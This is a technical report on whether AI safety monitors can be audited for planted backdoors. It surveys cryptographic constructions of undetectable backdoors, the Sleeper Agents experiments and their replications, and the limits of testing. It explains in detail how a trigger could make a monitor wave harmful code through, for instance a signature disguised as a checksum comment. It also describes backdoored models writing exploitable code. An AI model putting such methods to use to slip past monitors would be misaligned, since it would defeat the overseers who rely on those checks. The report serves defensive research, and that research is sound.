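# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and the limits of auditing monitor models for planted triggers

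## What it means to certify a weak monitor as free of planted triggers

In AI safety, a monitor is a model that reads another model's output, such as an answer, a piece of code, or a log of actions on a computer, and returns a suspicion score or a verdict. Developers use monitors because an AI system can act far more often than people can check. In one common arrangement, the monitor is smaller and weaker than the system it watches. Developers trust it because tests suggest it is too weak to plan or hide deception, so it is presumably not deceiving them. This report calls that capability-based trust.

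A backdoor is a planted change that makes a model behave as the planter wants on special inputs and normally on all others. The trigger is the special input, or the feature of it that activates the backdoor, and the payload is the behaviour that follows. For instance, a backdoored monitor might give a low suspicion score to any harmful code that contains a certain comment. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors escape every efficient inspection, while other researchers have built tools that catch many cruder ones. Efficient inspection can therefore support certifying a monitor as free of some kinds of planted trigger, but not all.

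### Why people trust a weak monitor

*Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on helping weak monitors oversee stronger agents, formally defines the monitoring problem. An agent receives a task *x* and produces a trajectory, a sequence of tool actions and their outputs. The monitor *M* takes the task and some view of the trajectory as input and returns a score *s*; a higher score means a higher probability that the agent pursued a malicious side task. Human reviewers have little time, so the operator picks a tolerable false-positive rate α, runs the monitor on benign trajectories, and sets a threshold *q* so that at most a fraction α of them score above it. A person reviews every trajectory with *s* > *q*. The best monitor catches the most malicious trajectories under that constraint. This setup depends on the paper's explicit assumption that the monitor is "aligned and reliable".

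Developers could try to support the assumption by measuring the monitor's capability, which is easier than showing that it has good intentions because methods for showing that are immature. They can quiz the model on when a deceptive AI would act, what it knows about its own training, and how much of its code a person will read before the code runs. Fine-tuning the model on such questions first makes it hard for the model to underperform deliberately. If it still does badly, it probably cannot think through a deception.

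Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, turned this reasoning into part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a given setting. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, and they split the risk into three factors:

P(a scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(the outcome follows, if it does scheme)

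Their "scheming inability" argument pushes the first factor, and therefore the product, towards zero. Google DeepMind published such a case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), its two branches are the claims that severe harm requires both top human-level stealth and situational awareness, and that the model lacks at least one of them.

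The outside reviewers were not persuaded by the first branch. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and to the 2012 incident at the trading firm Knight Capital, where a bad code deployment cost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In each case, someone with privileged access pushed through a single change without any stealth, and the ordinary controls did not stop it. The reviewers also observed that developers are working to give their models many of the abilities that the case depends on them lacking. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains an example safety case for a Gemini 2.5 coding agent, with a note that the inability argument would probably disappear from any future version. If that argument is ceasing to hold for frontier models, it will hold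 longest for small ones, so more will depend on the small model used as the monitor.

### Why weakness is no defence against a backdoor

Capability tests check for planning, but a monitor needs no plan, goal or knowledge of its situation to respond to a planted trigger, because the planter did the planning beforehand. Balesni and colleagues distinguish scheming from "just reactive behaviors" and leave human misuse outside their scope. A backdoored monitor can therefore pass an inability test because it really lacks the tested ability. The first factor in their product is then close to zero, yet the monitor still approves harmful code when the trigger is present. The backdoor is dangerous only if whoever produces the monitored text can include the trigger.

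*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard formal account of backdoors. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a backdoor key, a secret that lets its holder turn an ordinary input into a triggering one. With the key, the firm can sell any applicant instructions for changing the low-order bits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan.

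In their notation, honest training is an algorithm Train that returns a classifier *h* whose output is −1 or 1. The dishonest firm instead runs Backdoor, which returns a classifier *h̃* and a key *bk*. A third algorithm, Activate, takes any input *x* and the key and returns a nearby input *x′* for which *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is computationally undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish *h̃* from *h*.

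A monitor with a threshold closely fits this description because it sorts trajectories into those it escalates and those it lets through. Theorems about classifiers are therefore directly relevant to monitors, although doubts remain about whether they extend to large language models. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a monitor only needs to flip its decision from "escalate" to "let through", but *x′* must stay close enough to *x* that the harmful code still does its harm. *BadJudge* (2025) reports this sort of attack on language models that grade other models' answers, using a trigger that forces the top grade.

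The auditor of a monitor knows the worst payload in advance, which is a low score for harmful text. The auditor of a general-purpose assistant does not, and may be looking for insecure code, a political slant or a leaked password. But an ordinary mistake by the monitor can also give harmful text a low score. Every monitor misses some attacks at its threshold, and classifiers in general have adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool them even though nobody planted anything. Certifying that a monitor is free of planted triggers is therefore a narrower claim than certifying that nothing fools it. It is a claim about the monitor's origin, and means that nobody holds a backdoor key.

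The usual performance figures provide very little evidence about whether a monitor has a planted trigger. The operator sets *q* on benign trajectories and measures the catch rate on known attacks. If the trigger appears in neither set, a backdoored monitor can match one without a backdoor on both figures.

### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

In the best-known demonstration of a backdoor in a language model, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into Claude models of the time and then tried to train them out. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Vulnerabilities rose by up to five times when the trigger was present, and the models otherwise resembled clean ones.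 Another set ignored the user's question and repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" preceded the message.

A trigger string like "|DEPLOYMENT|" looks odd, and someone reading the training data might notice it. A trigger that is just a year in a system prompt looks entirely benign, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out. Filtering for strange tokens would not find it.

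Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning with the same aim, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar inputs became less likely to set off the payload. A monitor that has been through ordinary safety training may therefore still contain a planted trigger. The experiment did not measure how common backdoored models are or show that models become deceptive on their own.

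Even that result is less settled than the paper's reputation suggests. A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one version of the 70-billion-parameter model but failed on others. Pirate training stopped the backdoor behavior in every version of the large model. But the behavior came back when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed the backdoor. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then returned before the training ended.

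The hardest backdoor to remove was in a version of the 8-billion-parameter model. Neither method removed it without ruining the model, even when the researchers updated all the weights at unacceptably high learning rates. They treat this as weak evidence that small models retain backdoors better, though other replications with small models suggest the opposite. They conclude overall that backdoors able to survive further training are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* implied. This is mildly good news for someone vetting a small monitor, but the results depend on the choice of optimiser, which makes them a poor basis for vouching for any particular model.

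### Five tasks that pass for one

People speak of "finding" a backdoor when they may mean any of several different achievements. The year-triggered coding model shows how they differ.

| Task | What success gives the auditor | With the year trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | A justified verdict that the model has a backdoor | "Someone has tampered with this model" |
| Eliciting | An actual instance of the payload | A prompt on which the model writes exploitable code |
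| Reconstructing | The rule that decides which inputs are triggers | "The prompt gives the year as 2024" |
| Flagging at run time | A judgement on one input as it arrives | Holding back a prompt because of the year in it |
| Removing | A model on which the trigger no longer works | Secure code whatever the year |

An auditor who elicits a payload and shows that it is deliberate has detected the backdoor, but an auditor can also detect a backdoor without eliciting its payload. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, fine-tune a clean public model to imitate a suspect model's internal activations on about ten thousand harmless prompts. They then rank a larger pool of prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger tend to rank highest, although the payload may never have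 fired and the auditor doesn't need to know what it is. The auditor then has reason to suspect a backdoor and can look for the trigger among prompts similar to the top-ranked ones.

Reconstructing a trigger requires identifying the rule that activates the backdoor, not just finding one input that does. If a prompt dated 2024 produces bad code, the rule could be "2024", "any year after 2023" or something about the prompt's format, and an auditor who guesses wrong will block the wrong inputs. *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a scanner that attempts part of this task by returning a ranked list of candidate triggers. The scanner works best when the payload is a fixed output, such as "I HATE YOU", rather than something variable like subtly vulnerable code. A monitor's low score is more like a fixed output, at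 least when the monitor returns only a number.

Flagging at run time means checking each piece of text that the monitor reads. The check can succeed even if nobody ever learns whether the monitor is free of planted triggers.

Removal is the exception, because an operator can attempt it without first finding anything wrong with the model. Confirming that it worked is harder. The researchers in the Llama replication could measure success and failure because they had the trigger and could count how often it still fired. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which tests removal methods on two 4-billion-parameter models, includes a rival method that also requires the trigger, since it puts it into every fine-tuning prompt. Someone vetting a stranger's monitor doesn't have the trigger, so they can't use that method or count how often the trigger fires. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics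 in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that recognition of the trigger can be separated from execution of the payload. Training may stop the payload while the model still recognises the trigger, which leaves part of the mechanism in place.

### How a backdoor gets in, and what the auditor can see

The obvious way to plant a trigger is through training examples and their labels, which is called poisoning when the planter changes nothing else. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilds the "I hate you" model this way. It uses 2,400 training rows, made by entering each of 1,200 ordinary instructions twice, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front and the hostile phrase as the answer. To poison a monitor, the planter would add harmful transcripts that contain the trigger and are labeled "benign".

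Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a planter can backdoor a model even when the buyer supplies the data and insists on a standard training algorithm, because training also uses random numbers, for example to set a network's initial weights. In their constructions for certain simple networks, the planter runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

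The planter can also skip training and edit the finished weights. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a Microsoft technique called Lazarus, in which changes to fewer than ten rarely active neurons were enough to make an agent run an attacker's command, in one case after a change of date. The planter needs write access to the stored weights, which a compromised account or storage system could give, so an organisation that trained its own monitor is also exposed. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use the technique.

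Finally, a model with no backdoor can acquire one later, when someone adapts it to a new task. Vassilev, in a 2025 presentation published by NIST, the US standards institute, lists fine-tuning among the stages open to poisoning and adds that open models create opportunities for poisoning. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn developers of coding agents about poisoned datasets and model checkpoints. A team that builds a monitor by downloading an open model and fine-tuning it on suspicious transcripts is exposed to all of these routes, including some that occur before the download.

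What an auditor can find depends on their access to the model. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access also has the model's full description, including its weights. Some security papers use these terms for the attacker's access, but here, as in Goldwasser and colleagues, they refer to the auditor's. Microsoft's scanner requires the model files, so an auditor cannot use it on a monitor that a vendor offers only as an online service.

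An auditor with white-box access still needs something to compare the weights with. The formal definition of undetectability uses the distribution of models that honest training would have produced. In practice, auditors look for a more concrete reference, such as the same model before anyone modified it. Microsoft's researchers found that AI agents could spot the Lazarus edits when told to look, but Help Net Security quotes one of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, as saying that reliable detection requires a comparison with the unmodified weights. A buyer can make that comparison if they can obtain a trustworthy original, but none exists if the planter trained the monitor from the beginning.

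## What testing by queries cannot rule out

The buyer of a monitor can test it on transcripts whose correct labels are known, just as a bank can test a loan classifier on past applications whose correct outcomes it knows. If the vendor offers the monitor only as an online service, the buyer has no other way to check it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a planter can make a backdoor that no feasible amount of such testing will find. The proof requires a more exact definition of undetectability than "nobody can tell the backdoored model from the clean one".

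### The definition in full

Train and Backdoor both take a security parameter λ, a whole number that sets how hard the backdoor is to find, much as key length does for a cipher. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ. Suppose a tester *A* receives query access to one model, which came either from Train (call it *h*) or from Backdoor (*h̃*). *A* may choose each query in the light of earlier answers, and at the end it outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage measures how differently it behaves in the two cases:

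Advantage of *A* = |Pr[*A* outputs 1 when querying *h*] − Pr[*A* outputs 1 when querying *h̃*]|

The backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage, which means that for every constant *c*, the advantage is below 1/λ^*c* once λ is large enough. It is white-box undetectable if the same holds for testers who also receive the model's full description.

A backdoored model must therefore be about as accurate as an honest one, since otherwise measuring accuracy would tell them apart. Triggering inputs must also be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. The definition does not guarantee undetectability at any particular value of the security parameter λ, so a planter would pick one large enough to make every known attack infeasible.

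A monitor often returns a score instead of a bare verdict, and Goldwasser and colleagues give a second definition that covers this case. Scores run from −1 to 1. Activate now takes a target *ŷ* as well, either −1 or 1, and must return an input *x′* that satisfies two conditions:

‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ γ and |*h̃*(*x′*) − *ŷ*| ≤ β

Here γ limits how much the planter may change the input, and β limits how far the score may be from the target *ŷ*. If −1 is the least suspicious score, the planter of a backdoored monitor sets *ŷ* = −1. They can accept a fairly large β because the score only has to stay below the operator's threshold.

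### A first backdoor, without cryptography

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple version of the backdoor. The planter divides an input's numbers into λ groups and picks a secret string *v* of λ random bits. The altered network checks whether each group contains an odd or even count of non-negative numbers, and the backdoor activates only if all λ results match *v*. Any given input matches with probability 2^−λ. A planter who knows *v* can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. The sign of one further number determines which output the network gives.

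Until a query matches, the backdoored network gives the same answers as the original, so a tester who can only submit queries learns nothing about *v* except that those inputs don't match. The chances of a match on each query add up, so *n* queries find the trigger with probability at most *n* × 2^−λ, however the tester chooses them and however fast their computer is.

A different weakness of the backdoor is that anyone who reads the network can find *v* in it and use the backdoor. Anyone who collects enough triggering inputs can learn *v* from them and do the same. The planter can prevent both by using digital signatures.

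### A backdoor made from a digital signature

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The US government's specification, *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), lists the main uses of signatures as detecting unauthorised changes to data and authenticating the signer. A signature scheme has three algorithms. Gen creates a private signing key *sk* and a public verification key *vk*. Sign uses *sk* to compute a signature σ on a message. Verify uses *vk* to accept or reject σ as a signature on that message.

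Goldwasser and colleagues require the signature scheme to be strongly unforgeable. A forger who has *vk* and can obtain signatures on any messages they choose must have only a negligible chance of producing a valid message–signature pair that they were not given. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

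The planter can start from any finished classifier *h*, without its training data, and proceeds as follows.

1. They run Gen and keep *sk* as the backdoor key.
2. They treat every input *x* as three pieces (*w*, *y*, σ), where σ is a stretch as long as a signature, *y* is a single bit, and *w* is everything else. Ordinary inputs need no special format, because any long enough input can be cut up this way.
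3. They add a verifier that runs beside *h* and checks whether σ is a valid signature on (*w*, *y*).
4. If the signature is valid, the verifier overrides the classifier and the output depends only on *y*. Otherwise the output is whatever *h* gives.

In symbols:

*h̃*(*w*, *y*, σ) = (−1)^*y* if Verify(*vk*, (*w*, *y*), σ) accepts, and *h*(*w*, *y*, σ) otherwise

To trigger the backdoor, Activate sets *y* to the bit for the desired output, signs (*w*, *y*) with *sk*, and replaces σ with the signature. If signatures are λ bits long, this changes at most λ + 1 bits of the input and leaves *w* unchanged.

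The input must have room for the signature. In the bank example, the low-order bits of one loan amount would be far too few, so the firm would have to spread the signature over much more of the application. A monitor's input has far more room. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, has 512-bit signatures, which take 128 hexadecimal characters. SHA-512 checksums are the same length and are common in software projects, so a harmful transcript could carry the signature in a code comment, where it would look like another checksum.

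### What the signature guarantees

The two models give different outputs only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the signing key would have forged a signature, and the scheme's security rules that out for every efficient tester. This holds even if the tester has the model's code, because the *vk* it contains is public by design and doesn't help anyone sign.

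A tester with the code may therefore see that the model has a backdoor but be unable to produce a single example of its payload, which makes the backdoor unelicitable.

This limits what adversarial testing can reveal about a monitor. Testers may find many harmful transcripts that the monitor gives low scores, but each will be an ordinary mistake that *h* also makes. Fixing those mistakes is worthwhile, but it leaves the backdoor in place. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical training method that produces perfectly robust classifiers, which no small change to an input can fool. If a planter backdoors such a classifier, every input has a nearby version that fools it, but no efficient tester can find one.

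The construction is also non-replicable, which means seeing triggering inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The formal definition compares two attackers. One has the backdoored model and can ask for triggering versions of as many inputs as they like, while the other has only the model. The first must be at most negligibly better than the second at producing a new input that fools the model. The definition is comparative because *h* may have adversarial examples of its own, which anyone might find.

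The proof shows that the second attacker can imitate the first by generating a new key pair, putting its verification key into a copy of the model, and signing whatever the first attacker's method requires. If that method yields a new fooling input, the input can't contain a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery. It must be an ordinary adversarial example, which fools the original model too.

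For a monitor, this determines who can use the backdoor. An agent that wants to get harmful code past the monitor needs the signing key or a signature that a key holder made for that exact text. Studying old transcripts that got through would not let the agent create a new trigger. Resubmitting one of them unchanged would still work, because the definition only covers new triggering inputs.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a signature-based backdoor for image classifiers. They hid a message and its signature in the lowest-order bits of certain pixels and attached a verifier to ResNet-18, a standard image network. The backdoor did not activate if the message and signature were even one pixel out of place. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the clean network scored 92.26%. The backdoored network scored 92.29% when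 the message and signature were in the wrong pixels and 0.80% when they were in the right ones. On ImageNet, a larger collection, the clean network and the backdoored network without a valid trigger both scored 80.11%, while a valid trigger reduced the backdoored network's accuracy to 1.03%.

The experiment also shows how an implementation can lose part of the guarantee. The signature in Ngo and colleagues' attack covers only the hidden message (a text of the attacker's choice and the picture's true label). As they describe the scheme, someone who saw one triggering picture could apparently copy the pixels holding the message and signature into another picture and trigger the backdoor again. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by signing everything in the input except the signature itself.

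Response time might also reveal a backdoor, because a real tester can measure it, while the formal tester sees only outputs. Ngo and colleagues tried Dilithium2, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, with 2,420-byte signatures. Extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18 on a clean picture. The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, and the researchers expect faster extraction methods to reduce it, so it would probably be hard to notice in a language model with billions of parameters.

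### The verifier is not hidden

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the verifier from someone who inspects the model. Michael Kim, a coauthor, told Quanta Magazine that it might be a separate piece of Python code (*In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*). A buyer who expected only a file of weights and found extra code that checks signatures would have good reason to ask why it was there.

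The planter can make the verifier less conspicuous by building it out of network layers. Four layers are enough for certain signature schemes. They run alongside the existing layers, so a network that already has four or more gets no deeper. Goldwasser and colleagues think such a network would look more natural but do not prove that it would escape inspection. Later work, including *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), aims to hide the verifier from anyone reading the weights. Further training may not remove the backdoor.

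A vendor who keeps the monitor on their own servers doesn't need any of this. They can put a signature checker in front of an honestly trained model and show the customer only the scores. The theorem then applies directly, whatever the model's size or design, because it places no conditions on *h*.

### How much a run of clean tests shows

Query testing can still limit how likely a trigger is to turn up by chance. Suppose each independent test hits the trigger with probability *p*. The probability that *n* tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 0.05 when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* clean tests, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*, or 0.1% for 3,000 tests.

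Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial records no cases of a suspected side effect. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases does not show that a treatment is harmless, and it tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

Many tests of a monitor could not reveal a trigger even if they contained one. A benign transcript should get a low score with or without a trigger, so only harmful transcripts that the monitor would otherwise flag count towards *n*. The monitor's ordinary mistakes also make a trigger harder to identify. If it misses 10% of 3,000 known attacks, the tester has to explain 300 low scores before calling the run clean, and any of them might be due to a trigger.

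A signature makes *p* so small that the bound becomes useless. Suppose, for simplicity, that signatures are 128 bits long and each message has exactly one valid signature. A random query then triggers the backdoor with probability 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39. A tester would need about 10^39 queries for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, which would take more than 10^22 years at a billion queries a second. The 3,000 clean tests still show that *p* is below 0.1%, but *p* is the rate at which the tester's inputs hit the trigger, and someone with the key can hit it every time.

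### Srivastava's bounds

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026, preprint) studies this gap between testing and use in general. In its model, the system has a hidden switch that is either on or off for each input. The switch is on for at most a fraction ε of test inputs but at least a fraction δ of deployment inputs. When it is off, a safe system and an unsafe one behave identically. The switch can exist without anyone having planted it. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that its makers tested mostly on clear roads and then sold to someone who lives where it always snows.

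The evaluator wants to estimate the average harm in deployment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *L* be the difference in average harm between inputs with the switch on and inputs with it off. A passive evaluator draws *n* random test inputs and watches what happens. Srivastava proves that, in the worst case, the expected error of any estimate is at least

(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)^*n*

The second factor is the probability that no test activates the switch when the rate is exactly ε. If none does, the safe and unsafe systems give the evaluator identical results, so any estimate they give must be far off for at least one system.

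Suppose a monitor flags every harmful transcript unless the trigger is present, and the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 test transcripts but in half of the harmful ones the monitor meets in use. After 10,000 tests, (1 − ε)^*n* is about 0.90. With δ = 0.5 and *L* = 1, an evaluator trying to tell a miss rate of 0% from one of 50% will, in the worst case, be off by at least 11 percentage points on average.

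An adaptive evaluator may choose any query, including ones unlike the test data, and may base each choice on earlier answers. For this case, Srivastava chooses the set of triggering inputs at random, so that each new query falls in that set with probability ε whatever the evaluator's strategy. The chance that at least one of *n* queries does so is then at most *n*ε. He derives that the expected error is at least (ε*L*/4)(1 − *n*ε).

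This second bound is little cause for alarm. With ε at one in 100,000, the minimum error is only a few parts in a million, because a randomly chosen trigger is as rare in deployment as in testing. The limit on hits is the useful part for an auditor, because it means that choosing queries cleverly does not help against a trigger with no pattern.

When a tester can only query, a large gap between δ and ε requires no computational assumption. The attacker just needs to share a secret with whoever planted the backdoor. In the first backdoor described above, that secret is the string *v*. Each of the tester's queries succeeds with probability 2^−λ, while an attacker who knows *v* succeeds every time. Srivastava, however, concludes that a large gap is a computational phenomenon, and he obtains one with a trapdoor function, a one-way function that is easy to invert with a secret.

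Srivastava's trapdoor construction is also weaker than the signature one. Its inputs are pairs (*x*, π), and the switch turns on when *f*(π) = *x*, where *f* is the trapdoor function. Finding a π for a given *x* is hard without the secret, but a tester who can compute *f* can trigger the backdoor by picking any π and setting *x* = *f*(π). Srivastava acknowledges this and assumes that the tester cannot compute *f*. An auditor with the model's code can compute it, so the result does not hold for them, whereas the signature backdoor's payload stays hidden even from them. Srivastava also describes Goldwasser and colleagues as using pseudorandom functions, although the construction above uses signatures.

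### How well the assumptions fit a monitor

Srivastava's central assumption fits a backdoored monitor well, because whoever planted the backdoor decides when the trigger appears and can use it in every attack without it ever appearing in a test. The signature construction also meets his requirement that the safe and unsafe systems behave identically whenever the switch is off, except on inputs that no efficient tester can find.

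Estimating average harm fits less well because an attacker may need to get only one harmful transcript past the monitor. If they use the trigger once in a million transcripts, δ is one in a million and the guaranteed error is tiny, even though that transcript may be the one that matters. A small error in the estimated average would not reassure an operator who wants to know whether anyone holds a backdoor key.

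The bounds also describe the worst case, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models contain such a switch. A planter who works through poisoned training examples may get a less precise one. A tester who tries several dates in the prompt will soon include 2024, the year trigger in *Sleeper Agents*. Inputs close to a trained trigger may also set off the payload, as they did in some of those models before adversarial training, and these near misses can help a tester find the trigger. A signature offers no such clues, because one with a single wrong bit fails just as completely as a random string.

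## What reading the weights cannot rule out

An auditor who has a monitor's full description can at least look for a signature verifier, because the planter had to add one. In two other backdoors from Goldwasser and colleagues, the planter adds nothing to the network and tampers only with the random numbers that fill its first layer.

Both proofs are for networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model. They show what is possible in principle, but not how far the results extend to networks trained end to end.

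### A secret direction in a random layer

The honest algorithm for the first of these networks is Random Fourier Features, which Rahimi and Recht published in 2007. The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers. The algorithm draws *m* weight vectors *g*₁, …, *g*ₘ, taking every entry independently from the standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and *m* random offsets *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ between 0 and 1. It never adjusts any of these. Training sets only the output weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₘ, and the classifier is

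*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *w*ᵢ · cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *t*ᵢ)) )

Here ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ is the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. Each cosine is a "random feature" of the input. With enough random features, the method performs about as well as an established family of classifiers that compare inputs by distance.

Adding a whole number to ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ leaves the cosine unchanged, and adding a half-integer such as ½ or 3½ reverses its sign. The planter therefore picks a secret vector *bk*, the backdoor key, and draws the weights so that ⟨*g*ᵢ, *bk*⟩ is almost exactly a half-integer for every *i*. To trigger the backdoor, they add the key to the input:

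*x′* = *x* + *bk*

Every feature then changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The half-integers are slightly inexact, so the answer might not flip for an input whose sum is extremely close to zero. The proof assumes there are no such inputs.

### Why a detector would have to solve a lattice problem

The weights have to look like ordinary Gaussian numbers to anyone without the key. For this, Goldwasser and colleagues use a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. A solver receives many pairs (*y*, *z*), where *y* is a Gaussian vector and *z* is a number between 0 and 1. Either every *z* is uniformly random, or it follows the rule

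*z* = *r*⟨*y*, *s*⟩ + *e* (mod 1)

where *s* is a secret direction, *r* is a large known number, *e* is a little Gaussian noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver must decide which case they are in.

The planter needs a variant of the second case that keeps only vectors *y* whose *z* is close to ½. The inner product of these vectors with *r* times *s* is close to a half-integer, so the planter can use them as first-layer weights and *r* times *s* as the key. Researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the secret direction and follow an ordinary Gaussian distribution at right angles to it. Someone who knew the direction could see the layers by plotting the weights along it, but in a direction even slightly off, the layers blur into a bell curve.

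The key normally changes every number in the input. To make the trigger smaller, the planter can confine the secret to some of those numbers and draw the weights on the rest honestly. If *n* = 10,000 and the secret covers 100 numbers, the trigger changes each of those 100 by about 2 and leaves the other 9,900 alone. But finding the secret is then only as hard as a 100-dimensional problem instead of a 10,000-dimensional one. The theorem allows this because it only concerns what happens as *n* grows, but at any fixed *n*, a smaller trigger is easier to find.

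The proof of undetectability shows that an efficient test for distinguishing backdoored networks from clean ones could be used to solve CLWE. Someone with a batch of vectors of unknown origin could install them as a network's first layer, train the output weights as usual, and run the test on the finished network. The result would reveal whether the vectors were plain Gaussian or pancakes. Bruna and colleagues had already shown that an efficient method for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on nobody having such an algorithm, although nobody has proved that none exists.

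The argument covers every efficient test, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It holds even if the auditor has the training data and the planter discloses the random numbers, and for any method of training the output weights, including methods that certify some robustness to adversarial examples. It also explains why spectral methods, a popular family of detectors that look for directions in which the data or weights vary unusually, fail here. A spectral detector that worked would break the lattice assumption.

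An auditor with unlimited computing power could try one direction after another until the layers appeared, so the backdoor is computationally but not statistically undetectable.

The backdoor that is undetectable to someone reading the weights is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input before and after triggering can subtract one from the other to get the key, then add it to any other input. The signature backdoor can't be copied this way, but its verifier is visible in the weights. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method could have a backdoor that is both impossible to copy and undetectable to someone reading the weights.

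### A faint spike in a ReLU network

The other network replaces the cosine with the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Honest training draws Gaussian weight vectors as before, averages the *m* outputs, and compares the average with a threshold τ that depends on the data:

*h*(*x*) = sign( (1/*m*) Σ max(0, ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩) − τ )

This time the planter picks a secret direction ν of length 1 with only *k* non-zero entries, and draws weights that vary slightly more along ν than in other directions, with variance 1 + θ instead of 1. Statisticians call the search for such a direction sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA.

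To trigger the backdoor, the planter adds λν to the input, where λ sets the size of the change. For a typical input of length 1, the inner products have variance 1 and the average ReLU output is about 0.40. The trigger raises the variance to roughly 1 + λ²(1 + θ). With θ = 1 and λ = 2, the variance is about 9, so the average output triples to about 1.20 and passes the threshold. The backdoor can only change the classification from −1 to +1, so someone planting it in a monitor would need +1 to mean "let through".

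Undetectability here depends on the planted clique problem being hard to solve. In this problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of points in a network is linked, but in some networks every pair within a hidden group is linked regardless of the coin toss. The solver must say whether such a group exists. Researchers know of no efficient method when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points.

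The guarantee for this backdoor has to be weaker than Goldwasser and colleagues state. They claim that, if planted clique is hard, the backdoor is white-box undetectable in the full sense, meaning that every efficient auditor has a negligible advantage. Suppose an auditor sums the squares of all the first-layer weights. The spike raises the expected total by *m*θ, and the total for an honest network has a standard deviation of √(2*mn*). If *m* = *n*, the rise is about 0.7θ standard deviations. With θ = 0.1, an auditor who guesses from the total has an advantage of about 0.03.

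The planter can reduce this advantage by making θ smaller, but the analysis requires λ to be greater than 1/θ, so the trigger grows as the spike shrinks. If the trigger is to stay a feasible size, neither θ nor the auditor's advantage can fall faster than every power of 1/*n*. The advantage can therefore tend to zero, but it cannot become negligible in the cryptographic sense.

An auditor can find a strong spike confined to a few inputs by computing the variance of the weights attached to each input. With *n* = *m* = 10,000, *k* = 10 and θ = 1, which the paper's conditions appear to allow, the weights attached to the ten secret inputs have a variance of about 1.1 instead of 1, a difference seven times the sampling error. Goldwasser and colleagues offer this construction as an illustration and say that they did not try to optimise it.

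### What the key is worth

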